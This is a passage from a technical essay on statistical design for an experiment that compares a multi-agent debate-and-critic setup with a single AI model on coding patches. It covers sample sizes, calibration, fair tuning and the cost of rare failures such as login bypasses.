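| 10% | 6,183 | 1,546 | 687 | 248 |
| 20% | 12,366 | 3,092 | 1,374 | 495 |
| 29% | 17,930 | 4,483 | 1,993 | 718 |

The *PACE* experiment used 250 questions, and its interval was about five points either way. By this formula, if the systems disagree on 10% of tasks, 250 tasks are enough for a five-point margin. They would give only about a 26% chance of showing that two equally good systems are within a two-point margin.

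The 10% figure may also be optimistic for hard tasks. In Hu and colleagues' results, debate and the three-sample vote disagreed on 28% of MuSiQue questions for Llama and 20% for Ministral. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's two equivalent versions disagreed on 29% of tasks over two runs, even with sampling randomness at its minimum. The largest gap between any two of their three versions was 18 points, which was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When they repeated the run, the other version led by three points.

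Repeating each task reduces this noise. If two systems succeed equally often on every task and disagree only by chance, averaging five runs per task divides the variance by five. At 29% disagreement, the experiment then needs about 900 different tasks instead of 4,483. The total number of runs stays about the same, but the experimenters have far fewer tasks to write. Repetition helps less if some tasks are harder for one system than for the other.

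Related tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks, and the margins of error have to reflect this. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of data-analysis agents, contains many variants of the same 146 scenarios, so it calculates its margins of error by resampling whole scenarios. If 1,546 tasks come in groups of ten and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the formula for correlated checkers gives them the value of only about 550 independent tasks. For the same reason, the long-work part of the experiment treats each series of changes, not each change, as the unit of analysis.

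Another mistake comes from standard software. In Kotawala's example, with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the experiment needs 1,028 tasks. Three of five common calculators and formulas lead to 515, about half the number needed, if the user takes their per-group output and then applies the usual adjustment for pairing.

Suppose that out of 1,546 tasks, only the game succeeds on 80 and only the single model succeeds on 75. The single model is 0.3 percentage points behind, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 1.7 points, so it passes. If the split is 90 to 65, it is 1.6 points behind and the upper limit is about 2.9. The game is probably better in that case, but the difference might still be within the margin.

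### Repeated success, calibration and stability

Accuracy is only one of the measures, and each of the others needs its own margin. To estimate repeated success, run a system n times on a task and count its c successes. The share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate for four successes in a row is 70/210, or 33%. Raising the success rate to the fourth power gives 41%, and this shortcut overstates repeated success on average. Experimenters then average the estimates over tasks. In Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's experiment, the agent without a failure record succeeded on 54% of attempts and on both attempts for 38% of tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 29%, so some of the agent's success was more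 dependable than its accuracy suggests.

To measure calibration, each system must give a probability that its final patch is safe before it receives the hidden test results. A common measure groups patches by stated confidence and averages the gap between that confidence and the share that are safe, weighted by group size. For example, if 600 patches have a stated confidence of 90% and 80% of them are safe, and 400 have a stated confidence of 60% and 65% of them are safe, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. The experiment should also measure discrimination, such as the chance that a randomly chosen safe patch has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. The plan must specify how each arm produces its probability. When an arm selects one patch from many threads, the orchestrator could average the probabilities from the threads whose patches behave like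 the selected one.

Measuring stability takes more runs. Wu and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question with their harmless sentences and 30 without. They required the added sentence to stay on topic, leave the right answer unchanged, and do more than restate the question. Patches should be compared by their behaviour, such as which login requests from a fixed list each one accepts. Answers vary even when the prompt stays the same, so that variation should serve as the baseline. Testing a random subset of tasks would be enough and would limit the number of runs.

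Requiring the single model to pass on all four measures makes it more likely to fail even if it is as good as the game. If such a model had an 80% chance of passing each test and the tests were independent, it would pass all four only 41% of the time. The measures are related, so the true figure is probably higher, but the plan should still allow for some loss. Raising the chance of passing the accuracy test from 80% to 95% takes about 2,700 tasks at 10% disagreement.

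### Tuning both sides equally

A badly tuned baseline can make the game look good. On school mathematics, Hu and colleagues found that Ministral scored 90.7% with a single answer, 79.3% with debate and 74.7% with a vote. They suspect that the vote's sampling settings, which they hadn't adjusted for arithmetic, lowered its score. Comparing debate only with that vote would show a gain of 4.6 points, even though debate scored 11.4 points lower than a single answer.

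Reasoning effort matters just as much. On *Argo-Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points when its effort setting rose from low to medium, another 5.9 at high and another 4.0 at extra-high. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 14.9 points from medium to high and 11.5 from high to extra-high. Each of these gains is larger than a two-point margin, so the choice of setting could decide the dispute. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed no clear gain beyond medium, so one setting won't suit every model.

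The fairest arrangement is for each system's own supporters to tune it. Both teams would get the same practice tasks, budget for trial runs and number of working hours. They could change prompts, examples, effort settings, the number of threads and the rules for stopping. Each team would also report every design it tried and what the search cost, because a game's running cost doesn't include the cost of designing it, which may have taken 50 attempts.

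The final test then uses tasks that neither team has seen. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simulated search, keeping the test tasks separate cut false claims of a gain from 24.6% to 2.0%. The teams should also swap prompts before the test, so that each can object to hints that give away an answer or instructions that handicap an opponent.

### Pricing rare failures against extra tokens

Equal budgets show which system makes better use of the money. A developer also has to decide whether to spend it, particularly if a single model stops improving well before it reaches the game's cost. Let c be the extra cost of the game per task, f the reduction in the failure rate, and L the loss from one failure. The game pays for itself when

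f × L > c.

On *MKA*, one task cost $10.29 on average with Opus 5.5. A game that cost three times as much would add $20.58 per task. If it reduced failures by two percentage points, it would be worth using when a failure costs more than $20.58 / 0.02, or $1,029. If the critic's false alarms also blocked one more good patch in every hundred, and each blocked patch cost $200 of a programmer's time, that threshold would rise to $22.58 / 0.02, or $1,129.

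The same calculation is a good way to choose the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, uses two points because a smaller difference would be hard to measure on its 2,000 items, and advises users whose errors are costly to choose a smaller margin. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) allows three points, less than the smallest improvement it found from moving to a larger model. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, but neither reflects what a broken login would cost. If a failure costs $10,000 and the game costs an extra $20.58, a deficit of 0.2 points is enough to justify the game, so a two-point margin is much too generous.

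The most expensive failures may be too rare for the experiment to measure directly. If a login bypass would cost $1 million, the game covers its extra cost by preventing one bypass in about every 48,600 tasks. But even if a system completed 1,546 tasks without one, its true rate could be as high as one in about 515. Experimenters can plant bugs to measure how often a checker misses them, without waiting for a model to write one. Suppose company records suggest that a model writes a login bypass once in 5,000 patches, and that the critic catches 60% of planted bypasses while the single model's own review catches 50%. The game then prevents one more bypass in every 50,000 patches, which saves $20 per patch, slightly less than its extra cost. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the company's records, and planted bugs may be easier to catch than natural ones.

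Samani and Atkeson suggest another approach to errors that matter even when they are rare, which is to prevent them with an independently verified mechanism. For the login system, a program could refuse every request that lacks a password, whatever the patch does. If this safeguard works, it benefits the single model and the multi-agent game equally and removes much of the reason to use a critic.

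At $10.29 per task, running 1,546 tasks once costs about $15,900 per arm, or about $47,700 with three times the budget. It therefore makes sense to run only the best single-model arm and the full game on every task. The other comparisons can use fewer tasks, though their results would be exploratory unless the effects are large.

### Results that would decide the dispute

The single model's defenders would be right if it trailed the game by no more than the margin on all four measures, on hard tasks and with more than one current frontier model, and cost no more to run. If it cost clearly less, the result would be what *Confidence Is Not a Promise* calls an efficiency gain. If the one-thread arm matches the game, prompting and thinking are enough. If only the many-thread arm does, a single model can be as reliable as a game, but prompting alone can't make it so.

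The results would support the game's defenders if the whole confidence interval for its lead over a single-model system using at least as much computation lay above the margin. With a two-point margin and a true lead of four points, about 1,500 tasks would give an 80% chance of showing this if the two systems' results differed on 10% of tasks. The lead should also appear in a second run and with a second frontier model. The full argument about adversarial pressure, reputation and binding commitments would hold only if removing each ingredient shrank the lead. If a neutral reviewer did as well as a rewarded critic, the benefit would come from having a second reader, not an opponent. If described stakes worked as well as enforced ones, the commitments wouldn't need to be binding. If the placebo game did as well as the real one, the benefit would come from the computation.

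Several other results would leave the question open. If the true gap is close to two points, the interval will probably include the margin even in a well-run experiment. The game might lead only when the evidence is split and no single context may contain all of it. Or it might lead only when its critic comes from another company, and separate threads from both models might do just as well. The single model might match the game in accuracy but be less well calibrated, which would matter to a developer who reviews only low-confidence patches but hardly at all to one who reviews everything. If the answer differs between frontier models, a developer would have to repeat the main comparison with the model they intend to use.
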